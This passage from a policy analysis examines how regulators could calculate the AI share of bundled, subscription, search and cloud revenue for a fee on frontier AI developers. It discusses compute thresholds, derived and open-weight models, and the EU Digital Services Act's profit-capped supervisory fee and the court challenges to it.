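The accounts may not contain the split even where the standards apply. Accountants divide a contract mainly to decide when to record the revenue. If a customer receives the software and the assistant over the same month, the company records all $30 in that month however it splits the price, so it may never work out the AI share.

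This method needs only a few prices, most of which are public. Its main bias is to overstate the AI share, because the people who buy an assistant on its own are those who value it most. Many of the ten million subscribers would not have paid $20 for it. Specialist developers benefit when a bundler uses this method.

A company could cut the assistant's standalone price to reduce its fee, but this would rarely pay. Cutting the price from $20 to $10 would lower the AI share of the bundle to 29% and the fee by about $144,000 a year. If 100,000 people bought the assistant alone, the price cut would cost the company $12 million. But if hardly anyone buys it alone, the company can change the price at almost no cost, so the regulator should accept a standalone price only if the company makes a reasonable number of sales at it.

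### The price rise when AI arrives

The price increase when a company adds AI is even easier to find. It also fits Ofcom's test well, because the company would probably not have earned the extra $6 without the assistant.

However, this method leaves out customers who stayed only because of the assistant. If 5% of subscribers would have left for a rival without it, the company would have had 9.5 million customers paying $24, and revenue of $2.74 billion. The assistant would then account for the difference of $864 million, not $720 million. Under this method, a company that added AI to keep customers from leaving, but didn't raise its price, would report no AI revenue.

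A price increase can also overstate AI revenue, because companies raise prices for many reasons. If the software's price would have risen to $25 without AI, only $5 of the increase came from AI, and AI revenue was $600 million.

The old price also becomes less useful with time. If software prices normally rose by 3% a year, the $24 package would cost about $27 after four years. A product that included AI from the start has no earlier price. The method favours established software companies, especially those that raise prices shortly before they add AI. A regulator could deal with such increases by using the average price over the two years before the company added the assistant.

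The two price methods differ mainly in how they treat the bundle discount. A buyer who already has the software pays $6 more to add the assistant, while one who starts with the assistant at $20 pays $10 more to add the software. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what partners earn together, averages what each product adds across these two orders. The assistant gets the average of $6 and $20, or $13, and the software gets $17. This puts AI revenue at $1.56 billion, close to the result from standalone prices, but it relies on the same doubtful assumption that all ten million subscribers would have bought the assistant alone for $20.

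### A percentage set by the regulator

A regulator could avoid most of these arguments by setting the AI share itself. The FCC, the American telecoms regulator, has long done something similar for the Universal Service Fund.

In 2001 the FCC allowed companies to sell telecoms services in bundles with equipment and information services, and gave them two safe ways to report the revenue. A company could report the separate price of the telecoms service, without deducting any of the bundle discount, or it could count all the bundle's revenue as telecoms revenue. It could also use another reasonable method, but the FCC might later reject it.

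Both options favour the fund. In the subscription example, the first would count the assistant at its full $20, or $2.4 billion a year, and the second would count all $3.6 billion. An AI regulator could use such high figures as a default to give companies a reason to produce better estimates. As final figures they would be harsh, especially for a small company that could not afford the analysis.

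The FCC took a different approach to internet telephony. The fund charges only interstate and international revenue, but an internet phone company may not know where its customers are when they call. In 2006 the FCC let these companies treat 64.9% of their revenue from calls as interstate and international. They could instead report actual figures or estimate the share from a study of their traffic. The percentage came from the revenue reports of traditional long-distance companies, which the FCC thought sold a similar service. A federal appeals court upheld the percentage in 2007.

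This percentage is a precedent for using a fixed share, but it divides calls by geography and not one product from another, so it isn't evidence of what an AI share should be. It shows that a regulator can choose a rough figure from a comparable industry and defend it in court.

Fixed percentages need regular revision. The FCC set the interstate share of mobile phone companies' revenue at 15% in 1998, then raised it to 28.5% in 2002 and 37.1% in 2006 as people made more long-distance calls on mobiles. The AI share of office software could change faster.

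Companies also gain from choosing between the fixed share and their own figure. Suppose three companies each earn $1 billion from bundles, with true AI shares of 10%, 25% and 50%, and the regulator sets a fixed share of 25%. The first company measures its share and reports $100 million of AI revenue, while the other two accept the fixed share and report $250 million each. The total is $600 million instead of the true $850 million, and the company with the most AI in its product gains most.

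The regulator could reduce the loss by setting the percentage somewhat above the average. At 40%, the first two companies would report their true shares and the third would report $400 million, for a total of $750 million. More companies would then have to measure their AI shares, which the fixed percentage was supposed to avoid.

### Office software

In January 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the consumer versions of Microsoft 365, and Google added Gemini to Workspace. The two companies' prices show how much the methods' results can differ. The prices below are US list prices per user per month.

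| | Google Workspace Business Standard | Microsoft 365 Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Price before | $12 | $6.99 |
| Price with AI | $14 | $9.99 |
| AI bought separately | $20 | $20 |
| AI share by price rise | 14% | 30% |
| AI share by separate price | 63% | 74% |

Google's AI revenue per user is therefore $2 by one method and $8.75 by the other. Under the FCC's first rule for bundles, the whole price of both packages would count, because the assistant alone cost more than the package that now includes it.

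The $20 prices overstate the value of what customers now get. Google sold the Gemini add-on only to companies that already had Workspace, and stopped selling it when it changed the Workspace plans. Microsoft's $20 Copilot Pro subscription allowed much heavier use than the monthly allowance in Microsoft 365 Personal does.

Microsoft's price rise is unusually good evidence because existing subscribers could switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. The regulator can compare two versions on sale at the same time, so inflation does not distort the price difference. But a customer's decision to keep Copilot shows that they value it at $3 only if they knew about the cheaper plan. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled subscribers by not telling them about that plan.

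Microsoft's prices for businesses are harder to interpret. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the list price of Microsoft 365 E3, a package for large organisations, from $36 to $39. It had justified the increase with new security and management tools as well as AI, so counting all $3 as AI revenue would overstate it. Microsoft also sells businesses a fuller version of Copilot for $30 a month, and it can count that revenue directly when a customer buys Copilot separately.

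A fixed share suits these products best. The price rise is probably too low a measure of the AI share and the separate price is clearly too high, but a regulator could pick a figure between them, such as 30%, and apply it to every office package with a built-in assistant. That would count $4.20 of Google's $14 and about $3 of Microsoft's $9.99 as AI revenue. A company could ask for a lower share if it sold the same package without AI and told its customers about that version.

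### A consumer membership

Amazon's Prime membership includes delivery, films, music and, since 2025, an AI assistant called Alexa+. When Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026, it charged people without Prime $19.99 a month for full access. Prime cost $14.99 a month and included the same access.

Neither price method works here. Amazon did not raise the price of Prime when it added Alexa+, so measuring AI revenue by the price increase gives zero. Splitting by standalone price would attribute 57% of the membership fee, or $8.57 a month, to the assistant, which is hard to believe because people join Prime largely for free delivery. Hardly anyone has a reason to pay $19.99 a month for Alexa+ alone when they can get it with Prime for $5 less. Amazon may have set the standalone price mainly to make Prime look like good value.

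Dividing membership revenue by usage is no easier, because spoken questions, parcels and films have no sensible common unit. Amazon could count the members who use each benefit, but someone who orders every week and asks Alexa+ about the weather would count equally towards both.

Cost plus a return is the best available method. If Alexa+ cost Amazon $1 per member each month and the regulator allowed a 20% return, AI revenue would be $1.20 of the $14.99 monthly fee. For 100 million members, that would be $1.44 billion a year. The method still favours a company with cheap computing, but it gives a figure above zero for a widely used service without treating most of the membership fee as AI revenue. It also avoids counting a share of the delivery business's revenue, which a simple split by cost might do.

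### Search advertising beside AI answers

Unlike Ofcom's fee, a fee on AI revenue would require Google to divide its search revenue between AI summaries and ordinary results. The sums could be much larger than for office software.

Suppose search pages with an AI summary earn $10 billion a year from advertising, including $500 million from advertisements inside the summaries. A split by usage might count the full $10 billion, because every user of those pages saw the summary. A split by advertising placement might count only the $500 million. At 0.025%, the fee would be $2.5 million by the first method and $125,000 by the second.

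A third figure, based on Ofcom's test, is the revenue that Google would have lost without the summaries. Google told investors in 2025 that searches with AI summaries earned money at about the same rate as other searches. It also reported that in large markets such as the United States and India, the summaries had led people to make over 10% more searches of the kinds that show them. If both statements applied to the whole $10 billion, Google would have earned about $9.09 billion of it without the summaries, which would account for the other $910 million.

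Google could check that figure by hiding the summaries from a random group of users for several weeks and comparing what that group's searches earn with what other users' searches earn. This would measure the summaries' causal effect on revenue better than any of the other methods, and search companies already run such experiments routinely.

But a short experiment would miss the revenue from people who would gradually have moved to ChatGPT if Google had never offered AI answers, and keeping those users could be the main reason for having the summaries. The experiment might even show a loss, if people who read a summary clicked on fewer advertisements. A regulator could then use the revenue from advertisements inside the summaries as a minimum. Some of that money would have gone to advertisements elsewhere on the page without the summaries, but Google can look up the figure, and it cannot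 fall below zero.

### A cloud contract with a spending commitment

Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company in return for a discount, and can use the money for storage, databases, AI models and other services. The cloud company measures each service separately, so most of this apparent bundle needs no apportionment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went on sale in September 2025 at $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it produces. A customer that sent 3 trillion tokens in a year and received 600 billion would owe $18 million at list prices.

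The company still has to decide how to allocate the discount. Suppose this customer uses $100 million of cloud services at list prices, including the $18 million of AI, and pays $90 million after a 10% discount. Taking 10% off every service gives AI revenue of $16.2 million, while assigning the whole discount to AI gives $8 million. The company should take the same percentage off every service unless the contract sets separate discounts, in which case it should follow the contract.

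Unused commitments are harder to divide. Suppose the customer promised to pay $90 million but used only $80 million of services at list prices, including $18 million of AI. The services cost $72 million after the discount, and the customer must still pay the remaining $18 million of its commitment. That payment bought no tokens, but it did buy the right to use any of the services. Dividing it in the same proportions as actual use would add $4.05 million to AI revenue, for a total of $20.25 million. Under accounting standards, companies already spread expected unused payments in a similar way, so this should take little extra work.

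If an AI regulator copied Ofcom's test unchanged, it would count some ordinary cloud revenue as AI revenue. A bank may choose a cloud company for its models, then store all its records there. Some of the storage revenue "would not have been earned" without the models. Counting it would extend a fee on AI to cloud computing, and the cloud company would have to find out why each customer signed up. The law should instead count only what customers pay, after discounts, for services that run a model.

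Microsoft has let customers spend their Azure commitments on Anthropic's Claude since November 2025, so one contract may include models from several developers. The cloud company records each developer's tokens separately, and the companies can use certificates to avoid counting the same sale twice.

### When the threshold falls inside the range

No single method suits all four products, so a regulator would need to specify which one to use for each type. Companies would use direct records for cloud services, a fixed percentage for office software, cost plus a return for free additions to a membership, and experiments for search advertising. This would give companies less freedom than Ofcom does, and it would prevent two companies selling the same kind of product from reporting very different shares simply because they had chosen different methods.

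With a threshold based on AI revenue, a small disagreement about the AI share could still have large consequences. If the regulator set a fixed share of 14% for the $30 package in the earlier example, the company would have $504 million of AI revenue and be above the $500 million threshold. At 13%, it would have $468 million and owe nothing. The fee would be only about $126,000, but if the threshold also determined who had to publish safety plans and report incidents, the company might spend far more on lawyers and economists to argue for the lower figure.

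Basing the threshold on group revenue avoids the argument. The company's $3.6 billion from this product alone puts it well above the $500 million threshold, so the AI share affects only the size of its fee. If a legislature prefers a threshold based on AI revenue, perhaps to leave out companies that barely use AI, it could phase in the fee between $500 million and $1 billion. At 14%, the company would then owe about $1,000, and neither side would have much reason to argue over one percentage point. The legislature would have to phase in the safety duties separately, or base them on the models a company develops.

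## Dividing AI revenue among models and developers

If a fee applies only to revenue from frontier models, a company that has calculated its AI revenue still has to determine how much of it came from those models. This is hardest for subscriptions and bundles, because one product may use several models.

### Why one product uses several models

Large models cost much more to run than small ones, so companies send easy requests to a small model where they can. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions, a slower one for hard problems, and a router that chose between them for each message. Subscribers could see the whole system under one name, "GPT-5".

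ChatGPT also switched users to a smaller "mini" version of GPT-5 once they reached their limit on the main one, so a single conversation could involve three models.

Older model versions stay in use too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because many of them complained. Businesses often keep an older version because they have already tested their software with it.

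Some products, such as GitHub Copilot, let users choose among several developers' models or have one selected automatically. Customers who pay by the token also mix models. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), said his team began deciding which work to send to which model because Claude Fable was so expensive, while Claude Opus, GPT-5.6 and the Chinese models K3 and GLM were good enough for most code.

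### Four ways to divide the revenue

Suppose a subscription service brings in $1 billion of AI revenue a year. Its frontier model handles 20% of the tokens and a small model the other 80%. Businesses can buy tokens from the same models at list prices of $15 per million for the frontier model and $1 per million for the small one.

Out of every billion tokens, the frontier model's 200 million would cost $3,000 at list price and the small model's 800 million would cost $800. The frontier model's share is therefore 20% by tokens but 79% by list price ($3,000 ÷ $3,800).

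The other two methods need more information. Suppose those billion tokens came from 40,000 long requests to the frontier model and 800,000 short ones to the small model. Suppose also that running the frontier model costs the developer $5 per million tokens and running the small one costs 50 cents per million.

| Method | Frontier model's share | Frontier revenue | Fee at 0.025% |
|---|---|---|---|
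| Requests | 5% | $48 million | $12,000 |
| Tokens | 20% | $200 million | $50,000 |
| Serving cost | 71% | $714 million | $179,000 |
| Tokens at list price | 79% | $789 million | $197,000 |

Counting requests is the worst of the four methods, because a greeting counts as much as an hour of programming. When GitHub gave Copilot subscribers a monthly allowance of requests in 2025, it addressed this problem by counting each request to Claude Opus 4 as ten requests to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.

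Token counts measure the amount of work better, but they give a token from a small model the same weight as one from a model that costs ten times as much to run. Developers also break text into tokens differently, so the same page can be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another.

Weighting tokens by list price fixes most of this. It applies the standalone-price method for bundles to models, and needs only the developer's token records and published prices. The result depends heavily on the price ratio between models. At launch, GPT-5 cost five times as much as GPT-5 mini for both input and output tokens. With that ratio, a large model handling 20% of tokens would be credited with 56% of the revenue instead of 79%, if both models had the same mix of input and output tokens.

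The mix of tokens read and produced matters because developers normally charge more for the tokens a model produces. Suppose the frontier model costs $15 per million tokens produced but $3 per million tokens read. If it mostly reads long documents, it might read 180 million of its 200 million tokens and produce the other 20 million. The tokens read would cost $540 and those produced $300, which lowers the frontier model's share to 51% even if the small model still costs $1 per million for all its tokens. A regulator should therefore require separate counts of tokens read and tokens produced.

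As with bundles, a developer would gain little by cutting a list price to reduce its fee. A cut from $15 to $10 would lower the share to 71% and reduce the fee by about $19,000, but every business buying by the token would pay a third less.

Serving cost is useful mainly for models without a list price, such as one offered only inside the developer's own app. The developer would need to know which chips ran each model and for how long, and to decide how to assign the cost of idle chips. Some of these records probably exist, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Splitting one product's cost between two models would require more detailed figures than these.

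None of the four methods measures why people subscribed. If the free version of the app offers only the small model, subscribers may be paying entirely for the frontier model, even if they use it for a fifth of their tokens. Nearly all of the $1 billion might then count as frontier revenue under Ofcom's test of whether the company would have earned the revenue anyway. List price comes closest to that result here, which is another reason to prefer it.

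### Dividing revenue between developers

Dividing revenue among developers is usually easier, because money changes hands between companies. Suppose the maker of a coding tool collects $1 million in subscriptions and pays Anthropic $300,000, OpenAI $150,000 and Google $50,000 for tokens. If only developers owe the fee, each counts what the toolmaker paid it, regardless of which model the programmers preferred. If the toolmaker also owes the fee, certificates move the whole $1 million to the toolmaker's return.

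A regulator could instead divide the full $1 million between the developers in proportion to those payments, attributing $600,000 to Anthropic. Anthropic would then pay a fee on money the toolmaker kept, so the invoices are the better measure.

The toolmaker's own models are the exception, because it doesn't invoice itself for using them. If it also sold them by the token, it could use their list prices. Otherwise it would have to estimate their share from serving cost.

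### What the 10^26 definition leaves out

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change by the developer. A fee on "frontier-model revenue" would presumably use that definition.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations could leave out most of what a leading developer sells. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that. Some of them had set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds Anthropic's clarification that the figures include the training that follows the initial run, so the models stay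 below the threshold even when that training is counted.

In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan attributes the small amount of computing to rapid progress in algorithms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that such progress could put more capable and riskier models under the threshold, and noted that DeepSeek's latest models were already below it.

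Kaplan was counting models, but a fee would be based on revenue, and one expensive model above the threshold could earn more than five cheap ones below it. A 0.025% fee on all of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be $8.3 million. Anthropic has not published how much of that revenue came from models above the threshold. If they earned 20% of it, the fee on their share would be $1.66 million, and if they earned 80%, it would be $6.64 million.

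Under a cost-recovery fee, other developers would pay the difference. Suppose a regulator has to recover $10 million from two developers with $20 billion of AI revenue each. One earns a quarter of that revenue from models above the threshold. The other trains less efficiently and earns all of it from such models. The first would pay $2 million and the second $8 million, even though their models might be equally capable and dangerous.

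The threshold would also make the fee base jump when a model crosses it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and earns $500 million a month selling access to it. The developer then improves the model with another 3 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. After the update, all of the model's revenue counts instead of none, though customers may notice only a somewhat better model at the same price. The developer would have to record which version answered each request during the changeover.

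A regulator also could not check the classification from outside. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public clues, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, he concluded that some of them were probably below 10^26 and guessed that the Fable and Mythos models were above it. His careful outside estimate was therefore probably too high by a factor of at least three for some of the models that matter most to the fee.

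### Charging the developer instead

A fee on all of a frontier developer's AI revenue avoids nearly all of these attribution problems. Under both state laws, training a single frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never sells that model. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, its revenue from every Claude model would count, and the $8.3 million would not depend on which models customers used.

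This approach still relies on the threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which companies pay. A company with $20 billion of revenue from models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would owe nothing, although it would easily meet the laws' revenue test. Such a company becomes more likely as training becomes more efficient.

One answer is to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that this would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOPs. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this figure is too high for at least some of them. Sacks's objection has some force against safety duties that apply to every developer above the compute threshold. It has much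 less force against a fee with its own revenue threshold, because a developer with revenue below that threshold would owe nothing however much computing it used.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would leave such a change to Congress. Representative Lori Trahan has since released an updated bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the update as adding a federal floor for AI legislation and a new category of catastrophic risk.

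California may change its definitions first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state must make as it implements SB 53. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It has to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply the computing threshold before training because they plan their training runs, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

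The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted them, the state would have to oversee companies that have never trained a frontier model, and it would be hard to justify charging fees only to those that have.

A legislature could also define the frontier by what models can do. This would track the risk more closely, but it would make a poor fee base. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, and notes that the test configurations differed. With a cutoff of 135, a change in test settings could move a model's entire revenue in or out of the base. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) discusses a third measure, pretraining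 loss, which captures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, so this measure would not have shown the improvement.

New York's RAISE Act already contains the better solution for the fee. Before it mentions computing power, the Act defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A fee on revenue from all of a developer's foundation models would cover every Claude model, whatever its training run, and exclude a program that only ranks advertisements. There would be disputes about what counts as general, but only over a few specialised products.

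### Models made from other models

Developers build many models by starting from an existing model or by training on another model's outputs. Revenue from the new model therefore depends partly on the earlier model, which the customer never used.

The first case is distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model can keep much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the price. Neither state law mentions distillation, so whether the small model is a frontier model seems to depend on its own training run.

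Counting the computing used to generate the outputs would make little difference. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses to process that token), so generating a trillion tokens of training material with a model that has 500 billion active parameters would take about 10^24 operations. That would raise the total for a small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations to 2.1 × 10^25, still far below the American laws' threshold. The EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but the small model in this example would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold either way. The small model would count as a frontier model under the American laws only if they also counted the larger model's own training, and such a rule would cover any model trained on even a few frontier outputs.

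If one developer owns both models and pays a fee on all its AI revenue, the question doesn't matter. If the models belong to different companies, the one that sells the small model should pay on those sales, and the other should pay on whatever it received for the outputs, which may be very little. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company that had done this would be unlikely to report it on a fee return.

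Revenue from a customer's fine-tuned version of a model is simpler to attribute. A bank might use the developer's service to train a frontier model a little further on the bank's own documents. With 100 million tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters, this training takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The result is still almost entirely the developer's model, and the bank still pays the developer to run it, so the payment should count the same as a payment for the original version.

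Of the three cases, revenue is hardest to divide for products built on open weights, which anyone can download and run. The company that trained the model may receive nothing when another company sells a product based on it. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built on the open weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model, and its own training for the rest.

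Read literally, the state laws can leave this kind of model without a frontier developer, so nobody would owe a fee on it. Suppose one company trains an open model with 5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 7 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. But the laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition, and neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. A court might decide that the first company's training also counts toward the second company's total, but the wording doesn't clearly support that.

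*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that both laws place duties only on model developers. A fee law would therefore have to define when a company that modifies a model becomes its developer. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a test based on whether fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at market prices for cloud computing. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat the modifier as a provider if it adds more than a third of the original model's training computing. Cursor added about three times the original amount, so it would clearly exceed that threshold.

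The dollar test suits a fee better than the ratio test because an auditor can check $10 million of spending on computing against invoices, while the ratio requires a figure that the original developer may never have published. The dollar amount would need regular review as computing gets cheaper.

A regulator that wanted to trace revenue through these models would need a different record for each kind:

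| Derived model | Record of descent |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on a larger one's outputs | The larger model's name, version and owner; how many tokens of its output the developer used, and how it obtained them; the operations used to train the small model |
| Customer's fine-tuned version | The original model's name and version; who did the fine-tuning and when; the operations added; which company runs the result and bills for it |
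| Product built on another firm's open weights | The exact weights downloaded and their licence; the operations and money spent on changing them; the product's revenue and the dates when each version was on sale |

Developers that offer fine-tuning already need most of the second record, because they have to load the right version when a customer calls it. The third record is less reliable. A digital fingerprint can prove that a company is running an unmodified file, but any further training changes the fingerprint. Licences help a little. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Below those levels, a regulator would mostly have to rely on what the company reports. Who should pay when an open-weight developer has no sales of its own is a separate question.

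### When a single model is worth tracing

AI firms can trace revenue to a model at almost no cost when customers pay by the token, so a regulator could reasonably ask for each model's revenue even if it doesn't affect the fee. These figures would show which models businesses rely on most.

Dividing subscription and bundle revenue among models is worthwhile only if it saves more in fees than it costs. At a tariff of 0.025%, a company that spends $500,000 a year on separating its models would need to exclude more than $2 billion of revenue to save money overall. In the $1 billion example above, the entire fee is only $250,000, so attributing the revenue to the developer, without dividing it among models, is clearly enough.

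A large group with many specialised models has a stronger case for separating their revenue. Suppose a company earns $1 billion from one frontier model and $10 billion from speech recognition, translation and image-sorting systems. A fee on all its AI revenue would be $2.75 million, of which $2.5 million would come from the specialised systems. The company should be able to exclude those systems by showing that they are not foundation models, but it should not be able to exclude a general-purpose model merely because the training run stayed below 10^26. Otherwise, Anthropic could exclude most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

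Some regulatory costs come from regulating a particular model. If a regulator spends $400,000 testing a model before release, it can bill the developer for that amount. Direct billing is more accurate than any division of revenue, and it works for a model that has not yet earned anything.

The choice of method would matter more if the tariff were much higher. At 2%, the rate of Britain's Digital Services Tax, the charge on frontier revenue would range from about $1 million to $16 million, depending on which method from the first example was used. A legislature that wanted to tax frontier models at such a rate would have to specify the method in the law, and list-price weights would be the best choice. Taxing revenue from all of a developer's foundation models would still be better, because list prices are public, unlike training figures.

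## Charging firms with little revenue, no profit or very fast growth

The most serious objection to revenue as a fee base is that a developer may earn nothing from a model that is dangerous or expensive for a regulator to examine. A revenue-based fee then raises nothing for that model, however carefully accountants have attributed the developer's other revenue. The objection applies to models that developers keep for their own use or give away, services that people use for free, and laboratories that have nothing to sell yet.

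### Models that earn nothing

Developers often use a model themselves long before they sell it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It also said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. In the meantime OpenAI's staff could use the model, but no customer paid for it. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. Somebody would have to check that explanation before the model brought in any revenue.

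A free, downloadable model can need more testing than a paid one, because the developer cannot withdraw it after release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see how much help a malicious user could get from it. Anyone can now run the model on their own computers without paying OpenAI.

Free services may earn some revenue, but very little relative to their number of users. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it, yet a regulator worried about bad medical advice has as much reason to examine the free version as the paid one.

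The extreme case is a laboratory with plenty of money and no product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. It had said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The $3 billion is enough to train a frontier model many times over, since 10^26 training operations cost about $140 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their peak speed.

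A fee on all of a developer's AI revenue deals with much of this. OpenAI would owe the fee whether its staff were testing ten unreleased models or none, so its customers would help fund the oversight of models that earned nothing. A fee on each model's revenue would raise nothing from those models.

Total AI revenue is still a poor measure of how much work each developer creates for the regulator. Suppose a regulator has to recover $10 million from two developers with $20 billion of AI revenue each. It examines one model from the first developer and five from the second, at $500,000 a model. Each developer pays $5 million under a revenue-based fee. If the regulator instead bills them directly for the $3 million of examinations and splits the other $7 million by revenue, the first pays $4 million and the second $6 million.

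Neither method collects much from a laboratory that has no revenue and either refuses to submit a model or isn't legally required to. Under the California and New York laws, such a laboratory is below the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or pay the fee. The missing framework matters more than the missing fee, because other developers can easily cover one laboratory's share of a $10 million bill but can't describe how that laboratory handles its risks.

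When a developer only gives its models away, other companies may still earn a lot by running them for customers. If the law already charges cloud companies that sell access to models, it should count these sales too. But the cloud company didn't train the model and can tell a regulator little about it, and a bank that runs the model on its own servers has no sales to count. The developer should therefore owe a fee for training the model, whatever it earns.

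### Europe's profit cap

The EU caps its supervisory fee according to profit, an approach Google preferred for Britain, so the fee can fall to zero for a company with very high revenue. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges the companies that run them for the work.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation. The Commission estimates its costs for the next year and divides them between the services in proportion to their EU users, charging less for a service it supervised for only part of the year. It then caps each company's total at 0.05% of its corporate group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. The other companies pay any amount above the cap, again in proportion to users. If that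 takes another company over its cap, the Commission redistributes the excess again until it has allocated the full cost.

Here is how the formula would divide $10 million between three imaginary AI companies:

| | Users | Profit | Share by users | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | 500 million | $100 billion | $5 million | $50 million | $9.5 million |
| Chatbot company | 400 million | None | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
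| Small developer | 100 million | $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The search company has half the users but pays 95% of the cost. If it left the market, the regulator could collect no more than $500,000 from the other two companies, because the formula covers the cost only while at least one company makes enough profit.

The first year of the real fee had similar results. *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (Bloomberg News, October 2023) reported preliminary figures from people familiar with the matter. The Commission needed €45.2 million, of which Meta and Google's parent Alphabet would together pay about €31 million. X and Amazon would pay nothing, although Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022. Snapchat's owner, Snap, confirmed that it would also pay nothing.

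A firm's profit in a single year may be a poor guide to its ability to pay. Amazon made a net loss of $2.7 billion in 2022 because its stake in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, lost $12.7 billion in value. Without that loss, Amazon would have made a profit before tax. Rivian's share price therefore determined whether Amazon helped to pay for the supervision of its online shop.

Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* later put Google's fee at €22 million, and SiliconANGLE (2024) put Meta's at about €11 million and TikTok's at €3.9 million. Meta's fee is almost exactly 0.05% of its 2022 profit of $23.2 billion, so Meta had probably reached the cap. That would have left more for Google to pay, whose own cap was about €28 million.

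The Commission justifies the cap by arguing that a fee should not exceed a company's economic capacity. This concern is fair for a struggling platform with many users and few assets, but much weaker for a company that loses money because its investors want it to grow.

The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, with stricter duties from around the start of 2027. OpenAI's first full-year bill would come in late 2027, and its 2026 profit would set the cap. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, so it will owe nothing unless a large gain makes it profitable for the year.

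If ChatGPT had 5% of the users of all the supervised services, and the total bill stayed at the 2025 figure of €54.8 million, its share based on user numbers would be €2.7 million. Google, Meta and other profitable companies would pay that share instead. An AI regulator that wanted specialist developers to contribute should not copy this cap.

Counting users, as the EU does, is more promising because free users count as much as paying ones. It would still miss internal models and people who download a model and run it privately.

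### Meta and TikTok in court

Meta sued the Commission on 5 February 2024 over its first fee, and TikTok brought a similar case. Meta objected to the use of its American parent's worldwide profit and to how the Commission divided up the amount left unpaid by companies whose fees were capped, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Meta Platforms filed lawsuit challenging European Commission's supervisory fees*.

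At the hearing in June 2025, TikTok's lawyer said the method made the company pay for other platforms as well as itself. He also complained that the Commission counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. The Commission's lawyer replied that a company can use its whole group's resources to pay the fee, according to Reuters' *Meta and TikTok challenge tech fees in second highest EU court* (2025).

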